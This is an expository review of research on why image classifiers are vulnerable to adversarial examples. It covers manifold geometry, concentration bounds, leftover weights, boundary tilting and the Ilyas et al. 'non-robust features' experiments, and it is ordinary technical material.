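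The average distance to the nearest error grows only slowly as accuracy improves. Doubling it from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three designs on training sets of five sizes, and their errors were about as far away as the bound allows. On this dataset, then, explaining why a network makes any errors at all is enough to explain its adversarial points.

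The same bound need not hold for photographs, or even for MNIST digits. Unlike a sphere, which extends equally far in every direction, the set of digits extends much further in some directions than in others, so errors could lie far out along one of the longer directions. Gilmer and colleagues found a region that contains 1% of the digits and is 6.59 away from a digit on average. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, about five times closer than its error rate required.

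### Theorems for any classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a related theorem for points whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, as pixel values do. It applies even to a classifier that makes no errors on unaltered images. Suppose the classifier assigns a class at most half of pixel space, and the images of that class are nowhere more than U times as dense as uniformly random pixel grids. Take a random image of the class. The probability that the classifier gets it wrong, or gives another label to some point within a straight-line distance ε, is at least

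1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

This form comes from Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who corrected a typo in the original. For uniformly random pixels, U is 1, and a distance of 1 gives a probability of 99.3%. For an image the size of those in CIFAR-10, that distance is a typical change per value of less than 2% of the brightness range. The proof relies on concentration of measure: in a high-dimensional space, nearly all points tend to be close to any set that fills at least half of the space. The points with other labels form such a set.

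Photographs fill so little of pixel space that their U is enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the volumes of image classes. Even for 32 by 32 pixel photographs of pizza, one of their most spread-out classes, these volumes keep the bound below zero until the typical change per value reaches about 46% of the brightness range. Their attacks typically needed 1% or less. The off-manifold argument starts from the thinness of the image region, but this thinness also keeps the main proof from showing that adversarial photographs are inevitable.

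Shafahi and colleagues themselves argued that dimension isn't the main cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this doesn't change the best achievable robustness, except that all distances grow by the same factor. Normally trained networks were still much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, so the extra weakness came from training. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, which the researchers attribute partly to its more varied images.

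*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves a partial converse, that the data must be packed into a small volume if a robust classifier exists. How small depends on the classifier. One that always answers "dog" is robust on data with 95% dogs, but this doesn't imply much about how the data are packed. However, people recognise photographs reliably, which *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) counts as evidence that adversarial examples are not inevitable.

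Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 directly. They fixed the share of images that a classifier gets wrong, then looked for the error region of that size with the fewest other images within reach of an attack. They kept the search manageable by considering only regions on one side of a flat boundary. For attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255, they found a region that leaves more than 93% of images out of reach. The best region found with the earlier method in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) left only about 82% out of reach.

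The 93% figure shows that concentration does not rule out a robust classifier, but not that anyone can train one. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) obtained lower limits by requiring the errors to fall on images with uncertain labels, as real classifiers' errors tend to. Something else must still explain why the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks falls to almost nothing at this budget.

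### Letters from a known generator

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the off-manifold explanation on readable pictures of the letters A to J. A program drew the letters in many fonts and shifted, stretched and rotated them at random. By definition, the manifold consists of every picture the program can draw, and the program's settings serve as coordinates along it.

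The researchers attacked the same networks in two ways:

- The ordinary attack changed the pixels directly, within a budget.
- The on-manifold attack changed the program's settings. It computed how the loss depends on each setting, by passing the gradient back through both the classifier and the drawing program, and moved the settings in the direction that raised the loss. The result was always a valid picture of the same letter, perhaps turned or stretched a little more.

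Both attacks produced errors. Stutz and colleagues then measured how far the attacked pictures were from the manifold, and found that those from the ordinary attack were no longer on it.

Networks with a lower test error were harder to fool with on-manifold attacks, but their resistance to ordinary attacks did not follow their test error. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold adversarial images are generalisation errors, meaning images that could have appeared in a test set by chance but were found by a search. In line with this, training on such images improved accuracy on new, unaltered ones.

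The researchers also attacked real image collections, using generative networks instead of the drawing program. Those results depend on how well the networks had learned the manifold, so the letters are the cleaner test.

### 66 million squiggles

Kindermans and Staats extended this approach with almost unlimited training data. Each picture in their Squiggles dataset is 60 by 60 pixels and shows one curve, and the classifier predicts whether the curve crosses itself. A program turns 1,200 random numbers into 100 points along a curve, then sets each pixel's brightness by its distance from the nearest point. The program can also check for a crossing geometrically, so it can correctly label any picture on the manifold, including one produced by an attack.

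A standard convolutional network trained on 66,355,200 pictures, about 55 times as many as ImageNet has, classified 98.75% of new pictures correctly. It saw no training picture twice. The same network reached 97.95% with about two million training pictures and 89.35% with about 33,000.

The additional data did not stop ordinary attacks. An attack with an L2 budget of 0.15, which typically changes each pixel by only 0.25% of the brightness range, cut accuracy to 12.86%. The on-manifold attack changed the 1,200 numbers instead of the pixels. Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of this attack, the largest 256 times the smallest, and recomputed the correct label after each one. The most harmful size reduced accuracy only to 94.8%, an error rate of 5.2% compared with 87% under the ordinary attack. Larger changes did less harm because they often changed the correct label as well, or made the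 picture easier to classify.

The remaining on-manifold errors were mostly on hard pictures. Kindermans and Staats measured difficulty by how far the 1,200 numbers had to move before the curve gained or lost a crossing. About 6% of all test pictures were within the smallest distance they tried, compared with 53% of those the network got wrong without any attack. Pictures misclassified under the on-manifold attack were also closer to a real change of label than typical pictures, though not as close as the ordinary mistakes. The pixel attack worked on easy and hard pictures alike.

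In a second test, the researchers widened the manifold by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel to every training picture. Accuracy under the pixel attack with a budget of 0.15 was then 92.84% instead of 12.86%. They conclude that leaving the manifold explains 92% of the successful attacks.

The noise test is weaker evidence than the on-manifold attack. Random noise in 3,600 dimensions almost always has nearly the same length, here about 4.8, or 32 times the attack budget, so almost no training picture was as close to its clean original as an adversarial image is. The network learned to give steady answers over a wide surrounding region, which would also protect it if the linear explanation were right. Two other findings do connect the attacks to the surrounding space. The attack on the noise-trained network concentrated on the meaningful part of the curve, whereas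 the attack on the normal network spread a faint checkerboard over the picture. Yet when the researchers split the attack on the noise-trained network into a part along the original manifold and a part leading off it, the part leading off accounted for most of the attack's effect.

Doubling the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels raised test accuracy to 99.59% and accuracy under the strongest on-manifold attack to 98.62%, but it made the normally trained network more vulnerable to pixel attacks. Noise training still helped, though less. Accuracy was 88.52% with the attack budget doubled to 0.30 to keep the change per pixel the same. Kindermans and Staats expect this defence to become harder as resolution rises, because the volume around the manifold grows quickly.

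### How much freedom the manifold leaves an attacker

An attack confined to the manifold could reach an error from a typical point on the spheres, but it failed for about 95% of the squiggle pictures. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of directions in which a confined attacker can move. A sphere in 500 dimensions is 499-dimensional, so the attacker loses only one direction by staying on it. A squiggle picture depends on 100 points with two coordinates each, so its manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a space of 3,600. At least 3,400 independent directions lead off the manifold, and training on clean pictures does little to control the network's output along them.

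The number of directions can't be the whole reason, because the attacker confined to the manifold of squiggles could also move much farther. The largest on-manifold attack was 64 times the size of the most effective one but did less damage. Moving along the manifold changes what the picture shows, so a large enough step produces a different picture that the network often classifies easily. Moving off the manifold can change the network's answer without changing the curve.

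The spheres disprove the claim that an attack must leave the manifold to succeed, and the letters confirm that on-manifold errors also occur in pictures. But these errors become rarer as the network learns its task better. The ellipsoid network had none after 50 million training points, and on the letters and squiggles they declined along with the test error. The ordinary attack on pictures does not weaken in this way. For pictures with a thin manifold and plentiful training data, the evidence supports the weaker claim that most successful attacks leave the manifold and that those attacks cause nearly all the blatant mistakes.

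It is less clear how much of this applies to photographs. If neighbour-based estimates of a few dozen or even several hundred dimensions are right, photographs are more like squiggles than spheres. But Guth and colleagues found nearly full local dimension around densely textured photographs, where an attacker confined to the manifold would have almost as much freedom as on a sphere. A squiggle, which is a thin curve on a blank background, is close to the opposite extreme, so the squiggle result probably applies better to a photograph of a cup on a white table than to one of gravel.

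Training data are also much scarcer for photographs, and the labels less reliable, so networks trained on them should have more on-manifold errors. Kindermans and Staats note that noise training protected networks much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than on their curves. They expect noise training to be somewhat more effective with a larger and cleaner ImageNet, but they expect the resulting networks to remain vulnerable to adversarial images.

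## Why training leaves directions off the data unconstrained

The squiggle experiments traced most of a network's blatant errors to directions that lead off the manifold, but they did not explain why the network's output changes so steeply along those directions. One explanation is that training changes a weight only if the training images vary in a way that the weight responds to. Any other weight keeps its random starting value, which an attacker can exploit.

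### A weight that training never changes

Logistic regression, one of the simplest trained classifiers, computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and picks class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 otherwise. For a training point with label y, the loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)), and its gradient for weight j is

∂L/∂w_j = −y · x_j / (1 + e^(ys))

Suppose the inputs have 3,061 coordinates. Every training point of class +1 is at x₁ = 1, every point of class −1 is at x₁ = −1, and all the other coordinates are zero. Training steadily raises w₁, the weight on x₁. Every other weight multiplies a coordinate that is always zero, so its gradient is exactly zero, and those 3,060 weights keep their starting values however long training lasts.

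Suppose w₁ has reached 3 and the unseen weights are each 0.1 in size, with random signs. A point at x₁ = 1 has a score of 3, or 95% confidence. An attacker who moves each unseen coordinate by 0.01 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 3,060 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 3.06, to −0.06, and the label flips. The L2 length of this change is 0.01 × √3,060, or 0.55. To reach the boundary along the data direction, the attacker would have to move the point from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = 0, a distance of 1.0.

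This is the same sum of many small effects as in the linear explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues. Most of the weights have nothing to do with the classes, and the example also gives a reason why they are there.

The outcome depends on how large the starting weights are. A common choice is one divided by the square root of the number of inputs, here about 0.018. The off-data attack would then need a length of 3.0, three times the distance along the data. So leftover weights allow a small attack only if they are large enough compared with the trained ones.

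### How little of the surroundings the training points cover

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) studies the role of codimension, the ambient dimension minus the intrinsic dimension, in adversarial examples. CIFAR-10 images lie in a 3,072-dimensional pixel space, so if they had 30 intrinsic dimensions, their codimension would be 3,042. A classifier that resists every attack of length ε must correctly classify every point within ε of the manifold. That region has as many dimensions as pixel space, even when the manifold has few.

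They proved an upper limit on the share of the tube that is within ε of some training point. For a flat two-dimensional sheet of area A in d dimensions, with n training points, the limit is

(2π/d) · nε²/A

A grid of 225 training points on a 20 by 20 sheet puts every point on the sheet within 1 of a training point. But in 502 dimensions, balls of radius 1 around the training points fill at most 0.7% of the tube of radius 1 around the sheet. Nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer edge, and a ball reaches that edge only directly above its training point. For a k-dimensional manifold, the share of the tube that the balls fill shrinks roughly as the codimension to the power −k/2.

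The theorem limits what training on the balls can guarantee, but a network may still be right outside them. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, is usually right there. Moving straight off a flat sheet adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training point on it, so the closest point stays the closest. High codimension alone therefore doesn't produce adversarial points, which also depend on how the network extrapolates.

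Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this on two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3 and 1,000 training points each. As they added empty dimensions, normally trained networks became steadily easier to fool, even though the circles stayed the same. A nearest-neighbour classifier was almost always right on the attacked points, although the attacks had targeted the networks. On two parallel sheets with 450 training points in total, even adversarially trained networks made errors on perturbations no larger than those they had trained on, and higher codimension made these errors easier to find. The networks did better with 6,498 points, but still worse than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450.

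They also report that 93% of one-step attacks on the circles in codimension 500 pointed within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the data. This is weak evidence that networks are especially steep off the data, because more than 99.9% of random directions in that space are that close to perpendicular, and the direction straight to the other circle is also perpendicular.

### Theorems for two-layer networks

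*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) extends the argument about leftover weights to a simple neural network. The network's first layer has m hidden units, and each computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a ReLU. The second layer adds some of the results and subtracts the others, and the sign of the total gives the class. Training changes only the first layer. The data lie exactly on a flat subspace that leaves ℓ of the d input directions unused.

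The gradient for a hidden unit's weights is always a combination of training inputs, so it has no component along the unused directions. As in the logistic regression, that part of each unit's weights never changes. Melamed and colleagues proved that at any point of the subspace where k hidden units are active, the output almost certainly has a slope along the unused directions of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

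For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image with 2,974 unused directions and half the units active, this is about 0.49.

A steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee that the label flips further along, so they also constructed a change that flips it. They added up the leftover weights of all the hidden units that count towards the wrong class and subtracted those of the units that count towards the right one. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the units hardly interfere with one another. Moving along this sum pushes nearly every unit the way the attacker wants. The same direction works for every input, and the length needed is at most

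8√2 · N · (m/k') · √(d/ℓ)

where N is the size of the original score and k' is the number of active units that count towards the wrong class.

"Small" here means small compared with the input, whose length grows as √d if its values stay about the same size. The score of the least confidently classified training points grows much more slowly, because training nearly stops once the network is confident. The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) · log(m²d), which the researchers call a technical limitation. With 2,974 unused directions, it covers only networks with at most eight hidden units. If k' is a quarter of m, the formula permits a change 46 times the score, while an input of 3,072 values of size 1 has a length of only about 55.

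The theory also suggests two remedies. One is to start with smaller weights, because the slope along the unused directions is proportional to their initial size. Melamed and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. The boundary moved further away in the off-data directions and for unrestricted attacks, but hardly at all for attacks within the 32 dimensions. The other remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay constant of 0.0005, an otherwise untrained weight falls to 0.7% of its starting value after 100,000 steps. But engineers routinely train image classifiers with weight decay of about this strength, and attacks on them still work well, so leftover starting weights are unlikely to be the main cause of the vulnerability in large networks.

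Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the effect would vanish if training ran to convergence. Under suitable conditions, the trained weights keep growing without limit, and the leftover weights become negligible beside them. But this can take extremely long. In the logistic regression, w₁ must rise from 3 to 11 before the off-data attack has to move the input twice as far as the attack along the data, and reaching 11 takes roughly 2,700 times as many steps as reaching 3.

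Haldar and colleagues' own theorem covers networks trained to convergence in both layers. It assumes that the data form clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and that the meaningful signal lies in a d-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional space. Each cluster also has a small random shift in all D dimensions, and each image has a little noise. The network can use the shifts to separate the clusters, so its weights outside the signal's subspace come from the data rather than from its random initialization. They proved that such a network classifies new images of the same sort correctly with high probability, but that small changes outside the signal's subspace still fool it. As the gap D − d grows, the change needed per pixel tends to zero. The L2 length needed falls at first, then levels off at no less than the length that suffices within the signal's subspace. An off-manifold attack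 therefore gains mainly by spreading the same length over more pixels.

In their simulations, smaller starting weights or weight decay helped only slightly, as one would expect if the harmful weights come from the data. They also added grey borders to MNIST digits, which increases the number of pixels without changing the distance between any two images. Networks trained on images with wider borders were easier to fool, up to a point. They then raised the resolution of ImageNet dog and church images from 64 to 320 pixels a side. The ambient dimension grew 25-fold, while TwoNN estimates of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31, and the networks became more vulnerable. However, they used an L-infinity budget, which permits an L2 change five times as large at the higher resolution.

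### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, focused on directions in which the data vary slightly. Their reference classifier averages the training images of each of two classes and assigns a new image to the class with the nearer average. Its boundary is halfway between the two averages and perpendicular to the line joining them. Tilting the boundary about the midpoint of that line brings it closer to both averages, and at a tilt of nearly 90 degrees it almost touches them.

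A classifier loses almost no accuracy when its boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose the data are normally distributed and one direction has a millionth of the variance of another. Increasing the tilt along the low-variance direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels, but it brings the boundary about six times closer to the class averages.

To find out when training produces such a tilt, they separated MNIST 3s from 7s with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Regularisation relaxes this requirement for examples that are hard to fit. With the strongest regularisation, the tilt was about 4 degrees, and the changes needed to fool the classifier looked like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. With the weakest, the tilt was 83 degrees, and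 the changes were much smaller and looked like noise, as they do for deep networks. The error on new digits was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation, so the strongest tilt came from overfitting.

The SVM never tilted along the 145 directions in which the digits didn't vary, because a direction without variation can't help to fit the training examples. It tilted along directions in which the digits varied slightly. This mechanism differs from leftover weights, which don't require any variation.

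Tanay and Griffin also used SVMs to argue against the linear explanation. In one artificial task, the left half of each image was random noise and the right half was either black or white. The SVM had no adversarial images, since crossing its boundary meant turning the right half grey. In another test, they enlarged the images of 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side. The attack needed about the same change per pixel, so the higher dimension made no difference. This seems to conflict with the tests by Haldar and colleagues, but the result may not carry over to neural networks. An SVM's weights are a weighted sum of training images, so enlarging the images creates no leftover weights.

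Tanay and Griffin suggest that overfitting through a tilted boundary also explains the adversarial images of deep networks. But overfitting can't be necessary, because tiny pixel attacks fooled the squiggle network on most test pictures even though it never saw the same picture twice. Regularisation is also less reliable than the SVM experiment suggests, because its effect depends on how one scales the inputs. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits before training to have equal variance in every direction, the regularised SVM got 98.5% of new digits right, yet a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to fool it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt along low-variance directions.

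### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed a similar picture for deep networks in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. In a three-dimensional analogy, the images form a flat horizontal sheet with patches of cats and patches of guacamole. The network's decision boundary runs almost parallel to the sheet, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamole, instead of cutting vertically between the patches. A small vertical step therefore changes the network's label for a cat image to "guacamole" without bringing the image any closer to a picture of guacamole.

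According to the model, training first pulls the boundary towards the sheet and then presses shallow dimples into it around the training examples. This is easier when the score changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet, because the dimples can then be shallow. The researchers observed both phases with two-dimensional data in three-dimensional space. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell in the first few passes through the training data and then stayed roughly level, although it was already small before training began.

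They also generated artificial data with 128 intrinsic dimensions and 3,072 ambient ones, then divided the length of each attack step by the length of its on-manifold part. A random direction gives a ratio of about 4.9. For two curved manifolds the ratios were 33 and 18, so the attacks pointed off the manifold much more than a random direction would. For a flat manifold the ratio was 1.0001, meaning that the attack stayed almost entirely within the data. This is consistent with the theorem by Melamed and colleagues, which gives a minimum slope off the data but allows the slope along the data to be much larger. It also shows that leftover weights can be unimportant even when thousands of directions are unused.

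For real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. They used the directions in which the reconstruction moves as those numbers change as the on-manifold directions. They then ran the same attack without restrictions, only off the manifold, and only along it. The table gives the average L2 length needed to fool the network. The last column shows how many times longer an attack would have to be if the on-manifold directions were chosen at random.

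| Images | On-manifold directions | Unrestricted | Off-manifold | On-manifold | On-manifold ÷ unrestricted | Ratio expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

On-manifold attacks needed changes about four to six times as long, and on the smaller images these changes looked more meaningful. One added a loop to a 7 to make it a 9, and another recoloured a plane to resemble a bird. When the researchers split the unrestricted attacks into two parts, the on-manifold part produced only 8% of the change in score on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet.

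These figures are less impressive next to the last column. An attacker limited to a random 128 of 3,072 directions would also need a change 4.9 times as long as an unrestricted attacker's. The on-manifold attack needed a longer change than chance predicts only on CIFAR-10, and the difference was slight. On MNIST and ImageNet, the networks were more sensitive along the approximate manifold than in random directions. The shares of the change in score aren't independent support either. If a network is roughly linear near the image and the on-manifold attack needs to be r times as long, the on-manifold share is about 1/r², which gives 8%, 3% and 3%.

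The approximation is also coarse. On average, the reconstructions were 7.88 away from the originals for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, about 26 and 260 times the length of a successful attack. The mean squared errors that Shamir and colleagues report imply smaller distances, about 0.55 and 3.9, but even those are longer than the attacks. An autoencoder this inaccurate can't show whether an adversarial photograph is on the natural-image manifold. The experiments with known manifolds are better evidence on that.

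### Are any directions in photographs unseen?

The argument from leftover weights applies only to directions in which the training data don't vary at all, and photographs have few if any of these. Camera sensors add noise, and compression adds errors. Rounding brightness to 256 levels alone adds an error of about 0.0011 of the brightness range in almost every direction.

To support their assumption, Melamed and colleagues report that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 and 216 account for 95%. The remaining 2,856 directions still account for 5%. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the images vary by about 0.06 along a typical one of these directions, and by less along those with the least variance. An attack with an L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over all of them, moves an image by only 0.009 along each. The image would stay within the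 ordinary range in most single directions, and only the combination of changes would be unusual.

The logistic regression shows how strongly faint variation constrains a weight. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to one of the unseen coordinates. Averaged over the noise, the gradient for its weight is no longer zero but approximately

σ² · p(1 − p) · w_j

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The noise therefore acts like weight decay and pulls the weight towards zero. With p at 95% and a learning rate of 0.1, rounding noise alone would take about 170 million steps to reduce the weight to 37% of its starting value. Variation of 0.06 would take about 60,000 steps, which is within reach of ordinary training. So a direction that contains only rounding noise is unconstrained for practical purposes, while a typical low-variance direction of CIFAR-10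 is not. The noise that Kindermans and Staats added to their squiggles, with a standard deviation of 0.08, pulls about 5,000 times as hard as rounding noise, which fits the strong protection they found.

This calculation assumes that the noise is unrelated to the labels. In a finite training set, the noise will correlate slightly with the labels by chance, and a network can use those correlations to fit its training images, as the weakly regularised SVM did. Faint variation can therefore add harmful weights as well as remove them.

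The design of image networks also weakens the argument. The theorems concern networks in which every hidden unit has a separate weight for every pixel, but a convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the image. A filter covering 3 by 3 colour pixels has only 27 weights, and patches of photographs vary in all 27 directions, so training constrains every weight in the first layer. The network may still behave badly for unusual combinations of patches, but these theorems don't show that it must.

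Leftover weights also don't easily explain why many attacks transfer between networks. Two networks with separate random starts have unrelated leftover weights, and in thousands of dimensions two random directions are almost perpendicular, so an attack that relied on one network's leftover weights should hardly affect the other. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial images that don't transfer, so leftover weights might account for some attacks but not all.

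Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main open problem for their model and hope that the common shape of the image manifold will help to explain it. Chen and Liu (2023) develop this idea in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They describe a classifier's score as the product of a class factor and a distance factor, which falls with distance from the manifold the network has learned. In their main example, the distance factor turns negative beyond a certain radius, which flips the label. Two networks that have learned similar manifolds will then fail on similar off-manifold images, even if one classifies poorly. But the theory assumes this form for the score, which fits badly with the proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks become more confident far from their data. Attacks would also transfer if the faint variation in photographs carried real information about the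 labels, because separately trained networks would then learn to use the same directions.

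## Networks trained only on mislabelled adversarial images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the faint variation in photographs carries real information about the labels. They used an attack to push images towards a chosen class, labelled them with that class, trained a new network on them alone and tested it on ordinary photographs. The new network did much better than guessing, which would not be expected if attacks only exploited accidents in one network.

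### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E means the average over all images. A useful feature is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst possible change δ within the budget:

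E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images, but an attack can make its average negative, so that it points to the wrong class.

Suppose an image consists of two measurements. The coarse one averages 1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The faint one averages 0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. After scaling, the coarse measurement has a usefulness of 0.71 and the faint one 0.89, so the faint one predicts the class better. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.05 lowers the coarse one's usefulness only to 0.67 but the faint one's to −1.34. Ordinary training does not account for this difference because it computes the loss only on unaltered images.

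### Building the mislabelled training set

The experiment on CIFAR-10 had five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the ordinary training images. This source network classified 95.3% of test images correctly.
2. Choose a target class for every training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that replaces each class with the next one on the list, so that every bird becomes a "cat".
3. Alter the image in 100 small steps that lower the source network's loss for the target class, within an L2 budget of 0.5. This typically changes each pixel value by less than 1% of the brightness range.
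4. Label the altered image with the target class.
5. Train a new network from random weights on these images alone, and test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

Nearly all the training labels look wrong to a person, but the new network still classified 63.3% of test images correctly when the targets were random and 43.7% when they followed the fixed rule. Guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet photographs of nine groups of animals, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, they were 55% and 44%, so the result isn't limited to the usual test set.

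The fixed rule is a harder test because an image's visible content perfectly predicts its label, whereas with random targets the two are almost unrelated. For example, every training image that looks like a bird is labelled "cat" under the fixed rule. A network that learned shapes would call birds in the test set cats and score close to zero. The new network gave the label the rule would assign for 16.2% of test images and the correct label for 43.7%, so it relied more on the faint changes than on the shapes.

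As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with an adversarially trained source network, which makes little use of faint patterns. With the fixed rule, the new network got only 5.8% of test images right and gave the shifted label for 65.5%.

### Why meaningless pockets can't explain the result

Suppose an attack added only a quirk of the source network, a pattern that raises its score for "cat" but has no connection with real cats. The new network would learn that the pattern means "cat". It would fit its training images well but fail on photographs, where the pattern is unrelated to the class. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to rule out the idea that ordinary attacks exploit only such quirks. A pattern that the source network picked up by overfitting, as in Tanay and Griffin's boundary-tilting account, would fail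 in the same way. The changes that turn a bird into a "cat" must therefore contain something that also occurs, faintly, in real photographs of cats.

What the networks learn from mislabelled adversarial images might still be visible in principle, such as a trace of a cat's outline. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested this with ten simple features that small attacks can't reverse. A linear classifier that used only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images after training on the random-target images, but only 6.8% after training on the fixed-rule images. Part of the random-target result may therefore come from faint but robust cues, but such cues can't explain the fixed-rule result because they point to the wrong class in that training set.

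Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that training on mislabelled adversarial images is a special case of learning from another network's errors. He trained a network using only unaltered images with wrong labels, and it still classified ordinary test images better than chance. This can happen because a network's errors reflect what it has learned. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass a frog, and a second network trained on that label can learn the same association. Engstrom and colleagues accept the comparison but reply that the second network can learn something useful from these errors only if the first network's cues work on real photographs. Wallace's result makes the original experiment less surprising, but it does not weaken the case against the view that adversarial images exploit only meaningless quirks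 of a network.

### Removing the faint patterns from the data

If networks are vulnerable because they learn non-robust features, removing those features from the training images should make them less vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues did this with an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they altered another randomly chosen image until its last-layer features in that network matched those of the training image, then gave it the training image's label. In this "robustified" collection, only the features that the adversarially trained network responds to should be related to the label. They built a second collection in the same way with a normally trained network. The table gives accuracies on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, without an attack and under attacks with two L2 budgets.

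| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Normal | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robustified | Normal | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Built with a normally trained network | Normal | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images made a normally trained network partly robust, so the data contribute to the vulnerability. But the network lacked most of the robustness that adversarial training gives, and later tests found even less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, measured 18.9% robust accuracy at the larger budget with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. When they trained networks on robustified images by contrastive learning, which uses no labels and teaches a network to match two altered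 copies of the same image, robust accuracy was only 0.2% for an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

### Why attacks carry over between networks

Non-robust features could also explain why the same attack fools separately trained networks, which leftover weights do not explain. If a faint pattern predicts "cat" in photographs, separately trained networks will probably all learn it, and an attack that adds the pattern will fool them all. Tramèr and colleagues found that two networks shared adversarial directions, which would then be non-robust features.

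Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation by training networks of five designs on the fixed-rule images. The better a design learned from these images, the more often attacks on the source network fooled networks of the same design given ordinary training. The explanation predicts this pattern, but the evidence is only a correlation across five designs.

### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial images contain no such shared patterns. He trained one target network and ten others of the same design on CIFAR-10. His attack looked for a change that minimises

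L(f, x', t) + average of L(f_i, x', y)

where f is the target network, the f_i are the ten others, t is the wrong class and y the correct one. The change thus has to fool the target network while the others keep giving the right answer. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, this attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the images drew the same wrong answer from a freshly trained network. For an ordinary attack, the figure was 52.1%.

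He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these images. The new network gave the shifted label for 75.9% of ordinary test images and the correct label for 2.5%, compared with 23.7% correct when he used an ordinary attack. So it had learned the visible shapes and nothing useful from the perturbations. A network therefore has weaknesses of its own close to ordinary photographs, as well as weaknesses it shares with other networks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the attacks that exploit a network's own weaknesses "adversarial bugs".

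Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial images come from useful features. They also point out that Nakkiran's images don't transfer to other networks and that networks trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary images, which supports the link between transfer and learning. Their reply seems right, but it means their experiment can't measure how much of a network's vulnerability comes from useful features. Removing those features might leave a network just as easy to fool by other means.

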